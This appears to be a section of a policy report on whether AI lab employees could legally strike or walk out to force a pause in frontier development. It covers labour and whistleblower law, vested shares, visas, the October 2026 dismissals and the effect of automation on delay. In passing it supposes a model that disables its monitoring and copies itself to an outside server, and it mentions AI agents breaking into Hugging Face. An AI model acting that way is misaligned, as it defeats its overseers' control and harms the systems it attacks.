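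The need for a trade dispute is still the bigger obstacle to striking for a pause, although a strike over the punishment of someone who objected to a project could qualify. DeepMind's staff also couldn't strike just to support OpenAI's staff, because British law treats that as unlawful secondary action. To strike as part of a pledge across several labs, they would need their own dispute with Google.

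Doing only safety tasks is risky in Britain too. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a council housing officer did all his work for about five weeks except answering councillors' enquiries. The council had warned that it wouldn't accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal let it withhold all his pay. If DeepMind gave a similar warning, a researcher who did only safety evaluations could likewise work for three months without pay.

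### Unvested shares and visas

Even a signer with a good legal claim could lose a lot of money while she waits for a ruling. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, and she joins a walkout after 18 months, with $2.5 million still unvested. If vesting stops during a three-month strike, $250,000 of that is delayed, or lost if the company doesn't extend the schedule. Dismissal would normally cost her the whole $2.5 million, so even a 10% risk of it is an expected loss of another $250,000. The sums depend on the share price and the plan's wording, so it makes sense for each signer to read the plan before she commits.

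Workers on H-1B visas have less time to find another job after losing one. A new employer must file a petition within 60 days of the employment ending, or sooner if the worker's permission to stay expires before then. The worker can usually start once the employer has filed. Other frontier labs are the quickest to offer a capabilities researcher a job, but a pledge might forbid her to join them. Universities and safety organisations could sponsor some signers if they had posts ready before the pledge took effect.

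A strike is much safer than a resignation for workers on H-1B visas. Under US immigration rules, they don't lose their status merely by striking. The rules also make it harder to replace strikers with new H-1B workers, because an employer applying to sponsor one must certify that there is no strike in that occupation at that workplace.

| What happens | Unvested shares | H-1B status |
|---|---|---|
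| She signs and keeps working | Keep vesting | Unchanged |
| She strikes for three months and returns | Vesting may stop during the strike | Continues, but the strike doesn't extend her stay |
| The lab hires a permanent replacement | Depends on whether the plan still treats her as employed | Uncertain once the strike ends |
| She resigns or the lab dismisses her | Normally lost | Up to 60 days to find a sponsor |

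Organisers could therefore ask visa holders to promise only a strike, even if other signers promise to resign. They could also set aside money for immigration lawyers, since a visa holder who loses her job has only weeks to act, while a labour case can take years.

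## What whistleblower laws protect and what they leave out

Whistleblower law mostly won't protect signers who can't rely on labour law, because it covers people who report something, whereas a pledge threatens to withdraw labour. A researcher would be a whistleblower if she told California's attorney general about a dangerous model, but not if she stayed at home with a hundred colleagues without reporting anything, however good her reasons.

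Whistleblower law can still help some signers. It covers research managers, who usually have no right to concerted activity, and in some places it protects employees who refuse to do certain kinds of work.

### Refusing to break the law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, applies to employees in every industry. Advocate Magazine's *Protecting whistleblowers* explains that the law protects reporting violations and refusing to take part in them separately. Under subdivision (b), an employee who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe that one occurred. Subdivision (c), as reproduced by FindLaw, protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that "would result in a violation" of a statute or regulation, and doesn't mention what they believed. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeal court concluded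 that an employee who refuses must show that the activity really would have broken the law, so someone who refuses in good faith but misunderstands the law can lose.

No American law forbids training a frontier model as such. Training is most likely to become illegal through SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a lab commits in its framework not to train beyond a certain level of capability without particular safeguards, and managers order a run without them, the run would violate state law. Subdivision (c) should then protect a researcher who refused to work on it.

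But the labs write these frameworks and can loosen them if they publish and justify the change. They can also keep stronger promises in a separate document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking a promise that appeared only in the older policy might not have violated the statute. A framework may also let the company make the crucial judgment, as when OpenAI decided in September that its safeguards for Astra were good enough. A researcher who refused to work on Astra would have had to prove that this decision broke the framework, not just that it was unwise.

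Other laws could apply to particular tasks. An order to download pirated books for training data is a fairly clear case. A researcher could also refuse to restart a training environment that she knows lets AI agents attack real companies, although computer-crime laws generally require intent.

In each case, subdivision (c) protects only the employee's refusal to do the unlawful task, and a three-month stoppage would also mean refusing a lot of lawful work. Organisers could therefore add a separate clause in which signers promise to refuse any work that would violate their lab's published framework. That clause wouldn't need a minimum number of signers, because the law protects someone who refuses alone.

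### Reporting a danger under SB 53

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger even when nobody has broken the law. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

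A warning that AI might kill everyone easily meets the size requirement but may not be specific enough. Test results showing that a model had disabled its monitoring and copied itself to an outside server would be much stronger. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that employees may not speak up if they first have to estimate whether a new kind of risk could kill more than 50 people. It also notes that the definition excludes human-directed cyberattacks of any size.

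The protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but courts could read it more narrowly. A pretraining researcher may not be covered, although her signature matters most to a pledge. She is still protected if she reports a violation of SB 53, such as a misleading safety statement, because the general whistleblower law covers every employee. Neither law clearly covers contractors, who often do safety testing for the labs.

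An employee with these rights can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists, independent safety organisations or the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. Staff can use the channel if they sincerely believe there is a danger, but SB 53's section on retaliation protects them only if they also have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported fear could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under that section if her employer identified and punished her.

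If the company retaliates, a whistleblower can sue for damages and legal fees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). She must show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute. A judge can also issue an order against the company while the case continues. The civil penalty is only $10,000, too small to matter much to a frontier lab, so the lawsuit is the main deterrent.

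SB 53 is less useful for stopping the danger an employee reports. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if the company hasn't broken a law, and no federal agency has established authority over such risks. An employee could report a danger and keep her job, but the training run could still continue.

### Laws elsewhere, and the bill in Congress

New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of the state's Labor Law, would help signers more than California's. It covers contractors as well as employees, and they can report a danger that threatens only one person. It also protects them for refusing to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. A researcher in a lab's New York office could argue that this covers her refusal to train a model. Nobody has tested that argument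 on frontier AI, and she would still need evidence of a specific danger.

New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, but general whistleblower statutes matter more to an employee who has lost her job. Since 2025, Illinois's Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. Its protection for refusing work is narrower and concerns violations of law.

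The main federal proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect people who report security flaws that might let others steal AI technology, violations of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and the remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

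Senator Chuck Grassley's office says in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill has support from both parties and from 22 whistleblower and AI groups. But it will lapse if this Congress ends in January without passing it. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they would decide whether to take up a new version.

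Another federal proposal could weaken the state protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package of House bills that would replace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. California employees could still report violations of those rules, because section 1102.5 also covers federal law, but they might lose SB 53's protection for reporting dangers that break no law.

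In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers can report directly to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the whistleblower reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. The directive covers disclosures but not strikes, and an employee in San Francisco would struggle to use it against a dismissal there.

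| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Government, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California, SB 53 | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
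| New York, section 740 | Current and former employees, contractors | Violations of law and specific dangers to the public | Managers, public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Current and former employees, contractors | Security flaws, violations and ignored dangers | Congress, Justice Department, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay |
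| EU directive | Almost anyone with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Compensation under national law |

The directive doesn't bind Britain, where a separate law covers DeepMind's London staff. That law protects workers who report that somebody's health or safety is "likely" to be endangered. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" as more probable than not, so a researcher who puts the danger at 10% may not be protected.

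British law also protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect "other persons" from a danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook food he thought unfit to eat, and the appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public. A researcher who refuses to train a dangerous model is in a somewhat similar position, but she would find it much harder to show that the danger was imminent, because a training run takes months and bad food can harm a customer that evening.

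### A signer who reports a danger and then walks out

Suppose an alignment researcher in California tests an unreleased model and finds that it disabled its monitoring and copied itself to an outside server. Her managers decide to train a larger version anyway. On 1 March she sends the results to the attorney general. On 15 March a pledge she signed reaches its threshold, and she and 99 colleagues walk out to demand a pause. The lab dismisses her the next day.

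SB 53 protects her report because testing for such behaviour is her job, the results give her reasonable cause, and the law covers reports to the attorney general. It doesn't protect her for signing the pledge or walking out. If the lab's published framework required it to stop after such a result, section 1102.5(c) of California's Labor Code would also protect her refusal to work on the larger version, but not her refusal to do other capability work.

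The lab will say it dismissed her for walking out, which will be easy to believe if it dismissed all 100 strikers. But if it took the other 99 back, it will find it very hard to prove that her report made no difference.

The reason for the walkout also matters. If labour law protects the strike, the lab can't use it as a legitimate reason for dismissing an employee who took part. A strike purely to prevent extinction would probably be unprotected, and an unprotected strike gives the lab a reason to dismiss her that is independent of any danger she reported. She could therefore have a weaker retaliation claim than if she had reported the danger and stayed at work.

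A signer who wants to report test results should do so before the pledge takes effect, keep proof of the date, and leave the results out of anything she sends to the organisers. If she shows the results to other signers to persuade them to strike, most of them will not be among the recipients SB 53 lists for protected disclosures.

### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

OpenAI employees used to risk losing money they had already earned if they criticised the company after leaving. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his claim to nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

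OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms in May 2024. It told former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that the company had never used it to take anyone's shares.

Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements, though without a comparable threat to vested shares. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote on LessWrong that routinely using these promises conflicted with the company's mission and that it had started removing them in June. He said that former staff were free to reveal that they had signed such an agreement, and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

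In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower law protected reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them came from activity that wasn't yet illegal. They asked AI companies not to punish criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

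The AI lab employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter have since got part of what they asked for. OpenAI published its internal policy for raising concerns. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, about the company's employee agreements, and his office cited that letter when he introduced his whistleblower bill. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide anonymous reporting channels and voids contract terms that stop covered staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities. But it doesn't forbid companies to offer departing employees money for not speaking publicly, so a pledge signer who resigns should read any severance agreement carefully. No American law grants the boldest request in the "Right to Warn" letter, a general right for lab employees to publish confidential information as a last resort.

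The remaining problem is proving why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining staff notice. SB 53's burden of proof would help if her objections met the law's definition of catastrophic risk, but objections to an ordinary product launch probably wouldn't meet it.

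### The dismissals of October 2026

Both what a warning is about and who receives it matter in the case of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team asked the three researchers, among others, to come in and unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

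OpenAI first said, on 1 October, that the three researchers had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information" (Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026)). On 8 October the researchers published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside safety groups. The company replied the next day that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI didn't say what the further breach was in that statement, which is printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

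The researchers dispute the reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He was the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).
- Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal that AI companies avoid designs whose reasoning people can't read, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He denies leaking anything.
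- Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said that the access itself wasn't the problem.

Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. OpenAI says that it hadn't approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. He and Balesni think OpenAI dismissed them because of their work on safety. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether they're right, because OpenAI hasn't published its findings and the researchers can describe only what the company told them.

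Even if the researchers' account is accurate, whistleblower law fits their case badly. Balesni discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and SB 53 would protect that conversation if he was warning them about a specific and substantial danger. An argument about which designs the industry should avoid in future may not qualify. His contact with Greenblatt is harder to protect because SB 53's list of recipients doesn't include independent safety researchers. If a court found that a protected report had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to show its evidence.

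Whatever the real reason for the dismissals, they may have frightened other staff. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. The letter made a similar complaint, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Wang warned that more dismissals would follow "unless the employees take a stand now". The case also shows a practical risk for organisers, because an employer that asks to see personal phones can find a signer's messages about a pledge as easily as messages about a model.

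### What signers can say in public

A public pledge has to give reasons without revealing confidential information. American whistleblower law offers little protection to an employee who publishes a secret on a website, and section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. Since 2016 a federal law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A signer with secret evidence would therefore do better to take it to a lawyer, or to a service such as Psst, than to include it in the pledge.

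The published record is already alarming enough to explain the pledge. The companies have described their own failures in incident reports and system cards, and METR has published its account of the Hugging Face attack. Signers can also give their opinions, as David Robinson did when he left OpenAI. Safe wording could look like this:

*We work on frontier AI models. OpenAI and METR have both published reports on how AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. We do not think any company can yet control much more capable systems, and we will stop helping to build them on the conditions below.*

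A sentence such as "We have seen the test results for our next model, and they frightened us" is riskier. It gives no numbers, but it reveals that the model exists and did badly, and it gives the employer a reason to investigate whoever had access to the results. Signers can also confirm a rumour by accident. If members of a single team had signed a pledge against hidden reasoning a day after The Information's report on Astra, rivals would have taken the report more seriously. Organisers should base the pledge's reasons on public sources, use the same text at every lab and have a lawyer read any personal statements before they are added.

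Confidentiality also limits what signers can tell the pledge's outside evaluator, since at OpenAI they could lose their jobs for discussing a training run over Signal. Anthropic has an arrangement that would make it easier to share such information. In October it agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems and told employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures. If every lab had the same arrangement, signers wouldn't have to leak anything to the evaluator.

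## Whether a walkout would slow AI development

A walkout could delay AI in two ways. The strikers' work doesn't get done, and the company may agree to pause to get them back. Suppose 100 researchers stay out for three months and their absence slows the lab by 20%. The lab ends up about 18 days behind, or less if the strikers catch up afterwards. If the company instead responds to the threat by halting for six months, the lab ends up six months behind. Even a one-in-ten chance of that halt would add about as much delay, on average, as the lost work.

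Employees can also gain something without stopping work. Google DeepMind's London staff are due to vote on whether a union should bargain for 1,200 of them. The union's supporters want the right to refuse certain projects. Steinhorn reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that managers have apparently been "timid" about opposing the union.

### What a lab needs to keep training

To train a model, a lab needs computing power, data, software that spreads the work over thousands of chips, and people to decide what to run and deal with failures. A run already under way needs few of those people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system, and Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that normally takes two or three days. With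 that kind of help, a small crew could probably keep a current run going. A walkout would disrupt planning for the next model more, so the delay might not show for months.

Managers can also move computing power away from a team that has stopped work. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week, but that other models took up about 85% of what was freed. If a pretraining team walked out, its chips would similarly go to colleagues' projects, though those might matter less.

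The hardest people to replace are those who know which experiments are worth running and how the lab's unpublished methods work. One commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argued that talent is scarce because only a few thousand people have had access to large clusters of chips, and that tens of thousands more could learn. If so, the shortage won't last, but a lab still couldn't train replacements during a three-month strike. It could hire from rival labs if their staff weren't also on strike.

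Obsolete says that researchers can command billion-dollar pay packages, which is decent evidence that they are hard to replace. But companies are also paying to keep them away from competitors, and only a few people earn anything close to that much. A hundred signers, about 1% of OpenAI's staff and 2% of Anthropic's by Andrew Trask's count, might include none of those few.

The labs' history suggests they can survive losing senior people. Several of OpenAI's leading researchers left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. It lost Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Mira Murati in 2024, but by April 2026 its GPT-5.5 Pro led the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score.

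Meta had a harder time. Most of the researchers who wrote its 2023 paper on Llama had left by the time Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, though other problems may have contributed. Meta then hired heavily from its rivals, and a year later its Muse Spark model scored 155 on the index, against 158 for the leading model. Losing its experts may have set Meta back by about a year, but people left both companies over months or years, so these cases don't show what would happen if 100 researchers left at once.

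### How much of the work AI already does

The labs published several measures of automation in 2026, and each counts something different. The code figure below comes from Anthropic. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's newer index, which grades research and development tasks from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The last figure comes from OpenAI.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
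|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's merged code | Lines added to its production code that it can attribute to Claude | More than 80% in May |
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Work in which Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work | 3.1 in mid-August |

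None of these figures measures the share of researchers a lab could do without. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many people they can replace. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds to the total. In March, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its best model compared with working without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic considers somewhat too high.

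The same reports show that agents still depend on people for direction. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Anthropic found no work at the fully autonomous level of its index.

Anthropic tested its models' research judgment on 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice. It showed the models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A lab that replaced its researchers' judgment with Claude's would therefore avoid some mistakes but lose many good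 decisions.

Outsiders can check little of this. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how much real research AI has automated. In February Anthropic argued that its Opus 4.6 model couldn't easily replace even junior researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that staff surveys like Anthropic's are hard to calibrate, and that AI could greatly speed up research before it replaces anyone.

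### Whether researchers' leverage has peaked

Obsolete and Scott Alexander both think researchers will soon lose their leverage, but automation may be increasing it for now. Anthropic says that each researcher now directs far more work and that human code review has become a bottleneck. If the reviewers stopped work, code written by AI agents would build up unreviewed.

The same tools also help whoever stays. Suppose agents do quadruple each person's output, and 70% of a lab's researchers walk out. The remaining 30% would still produce 1.2 times as much as the whole staff did without AI. The lab's research would continue, but it would fall behind rivals that had the same tools and a full staff, so its managers would still want the strikers back.

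The effect of a walkout also depends on who stays. Researchers at the 90th percentile of agent use at OpenAI use more than $7,000 of computing a day, compared with about $600 for the median researcher. Fortune (2026) reported that a few seem comfortable running many agents while most use them hesitantly. If the heavy users keep working, a walkout by everyone else may slow the company's work less than one would expect from the number who quit.

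Employees' leverage will fall sharply once AI agents can choose experiments as well as run them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. The speed of that increase makes the warnings plausible, but the timing is uncertain because people could keep supervising the work for years. A useful measure for organisers is how often people have to intervene in long tasks. If that rate drops close to zero, a threat to withhold labour will have lost most of its force, whatever proportion of the code the models write.

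### The delay when a rival keeps going

Even a complete stoppage at the leading labs may delay the frontier, meaning the most capable model anyone has, by less than the length of the stoppage. Suppose they stop for six months while a rival four months behind keeps its usual pace. The rival reaches the point where they stopped after four months and spends the other two going further. The frontier has then moved two months ahead instead of six, a delay of four months, and the former leaders return to work two months behind.

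In general, if the stoppage lasts *T* months and the rival starts *g* months behind and works at *r* times its usual pace, the delay is *T* − max(0, *rT* − *g*). This assumes that everyone returns to their old pace afterwards. A rival that depends on the leaders' results would slow down without them, while one that hired the leavers might speed up:

| Length of stoppage and rival's starting gap | Rival at half pace | Rival at usual pace | Rival 25% faster |
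|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, four behind | 6 months' delay | 4 | 2.5 |
| Six months, seven behind | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Twelve months, four behind | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Twelve months, seven behind | 12 | 7 | 4 |

If a rival is four months behind and keeps its pace, doubling the stoppage from six months to twelve adds no further delay. The last column is also a good reason to ask signers to promise not to join a rival, even though a court might not enforce that promise.

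The three-month limit in the sample pledge does better on this measure. A rival four months behind couldn't catch up in that time, so the stoppage would delay the frontier by the full three months. But the leaders would then be only one month ahead, so a second three-month stoppage soon afterwards would delay the frontier by only one month.

All these figures assume that the leading labs stop completely, which a few hundred strikers probably couldn't achieve by themselves. If a walkout slowed the leaders by 20% for six months, frontier progress would be delayed by 1.2 months and the rival would never catch up. The risk of a rival catching up therefore mostly affects a walkout that has already won a full pause.

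### How far behind the rivals are

In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. Its average lag for Chinese models since 2023 is seven months, with a range of four to 14 (Epoch AI). The two groups overlap because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

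Other estimates vary by skill. Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). On an Epoch AI test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

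These lags measure how long ago a leading lab released a model with the same score, not how long the rival needs to reach the frontier. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matches a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index when the best closed model scored 60, and nobody knows how long it would take to gain the other nine points. The estimates also leave out unreleased models, such as the version of Astra that OpenAI shelved in September. Companies can tune their models to public benchmarks too, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

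The estimates don't show whether the rival could keep its pace if it had nobody to copy. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, describes a cycle in which one lab jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and reproduce it. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, speeds this up. Many Chinese and open-model companies also have far less computing power than the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

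A rival like that could keep copying the leaders' released models, which would still be available, until it caught up. It would probably slow down after that. If it took four months to catch up at its usual pace and then moved at half pace for the next two, a six-month stoppage would delay the frontier by five months.

An American lab that stayed out of the pledge would be a bigger problem. In April, Meta's Muse Spark scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier (Epoch AI), although the margins of error are wide. Meta also has enormous computing power of its own. If it kept going from two months behind, a six-month stoppage everywhere else would delay the frontier by only two months. So organisers who can't recruit in China may still win a useful delay, but they would lose most of it if Meta's staff didn't join.

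### Staff who would leave because of a pause

A company that gives in to the strikers may lose other employees. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that the people who build frontier models would have the most to lose from a pause, and that they often have the status and connections to bring colleagues with them. It says a backlash as large as the one over Altman's dismissal in 2023 would not be surprising. If these people moved to a lab that was still training, they would take inside knowledge with them, and a company that expects this has a strong reason never to pause.

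A fairly small group of employees who oppose a pause could outweigh the strikers. Suppose 100 researchers will stay out for three months if the company refuses to pause, and 50 others will leave for good if it agrees. The company would lose 300 months of work by refusing and 600 in the first year by agreeing, in addition to whatever it loses from the pause itself. The opponents' threat is also easier to believe, because a rival would pay them to carry on with work they like.

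The post is an argument rather than a study, and its writer claims to know almost nothing about how the labs are run. The pauses of 2026 are a poor test of that argument, since hardly anyone changes jobs over an eleven-day stoppage. But managers deciding whether to concede would surely consider the argument.

The opponents' threat to leave is weaker if every leading lab pauses at once, because opponents would have fewer places to go. The post also suggests that labs run internal prediction markets on the chance of a pause, so that staff get some warning. One commenter proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if the company stops training. Another thought this more practical than it sounds, since software companies often move people between very different teams. Strikers could make that plan one of their demands. It would be a small burden on the company, and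 fewer people would leave if it later paused.

### Whether a walkout would move governments

Supporters of a walkout reply that its main purpose is political, and that the months of delay are secondary. They hope that researchers who give up their pay will persuade governments to agree to an international halt, which would cover every frontier rival. A 5% chance of a two-year halt gives an average delay of 1.2 months, twice the 18 days of lost work in the first example. The 5% is invented, though, and most of the case for a walkout depends on the real probability.

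Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need several labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It expects a pause by one lab to change who leads, but not to start the wider discussion that is missing. A walkout can't create an inspection system, but it might give politicians a reason to build one.

They have reasons not to. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to hopes for AI, and that officials feared losing the lead to China. At the end of that month, a Senate bill on frontier AI stalled over the Commerce Department's powers and the government's dispute with Anthropic, according to MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). "Pacing the Frontier" appeared the same week. The senators were already paying attention to AI, so more attention seems unlikely to have settled either disagreement.

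A walkout could also lead governments to intervene to keep AI development going. One commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* expected that as AI became more powerful, governments would nationalise the labs, forbid researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else, and press ahead with military uses. That is speculation, but Finland's parliament took only weeks to pass a law against nurses' resignations.

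Organisers could tell whether a walkout had moved a government if they decided beforehand what would count as evidence. They could choose a bill that requires a pause or pays for inspections, and record where each member of the relevant committee stands on it. It would be good evidence if members changed sides within a few months and gave the walkout as their reason, particularly if their private messages from the time later confirmed it. Hearings and worried speeches would be much weaker evidence, because there were already plenty of both in 2026. News that executives were discussing a slowdown with the White House would also be much weaker evidence, because Altman said in July that he had already done so.

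A new accident at a lab in the same month would make the cause harder to identify, as an accident did with the resignations of 2026. But if a year passed without an accident and nobody on the committee had changed position, the organisers should accept that the walkout's only effects were the strikers' lost work and any concessions from their employers.
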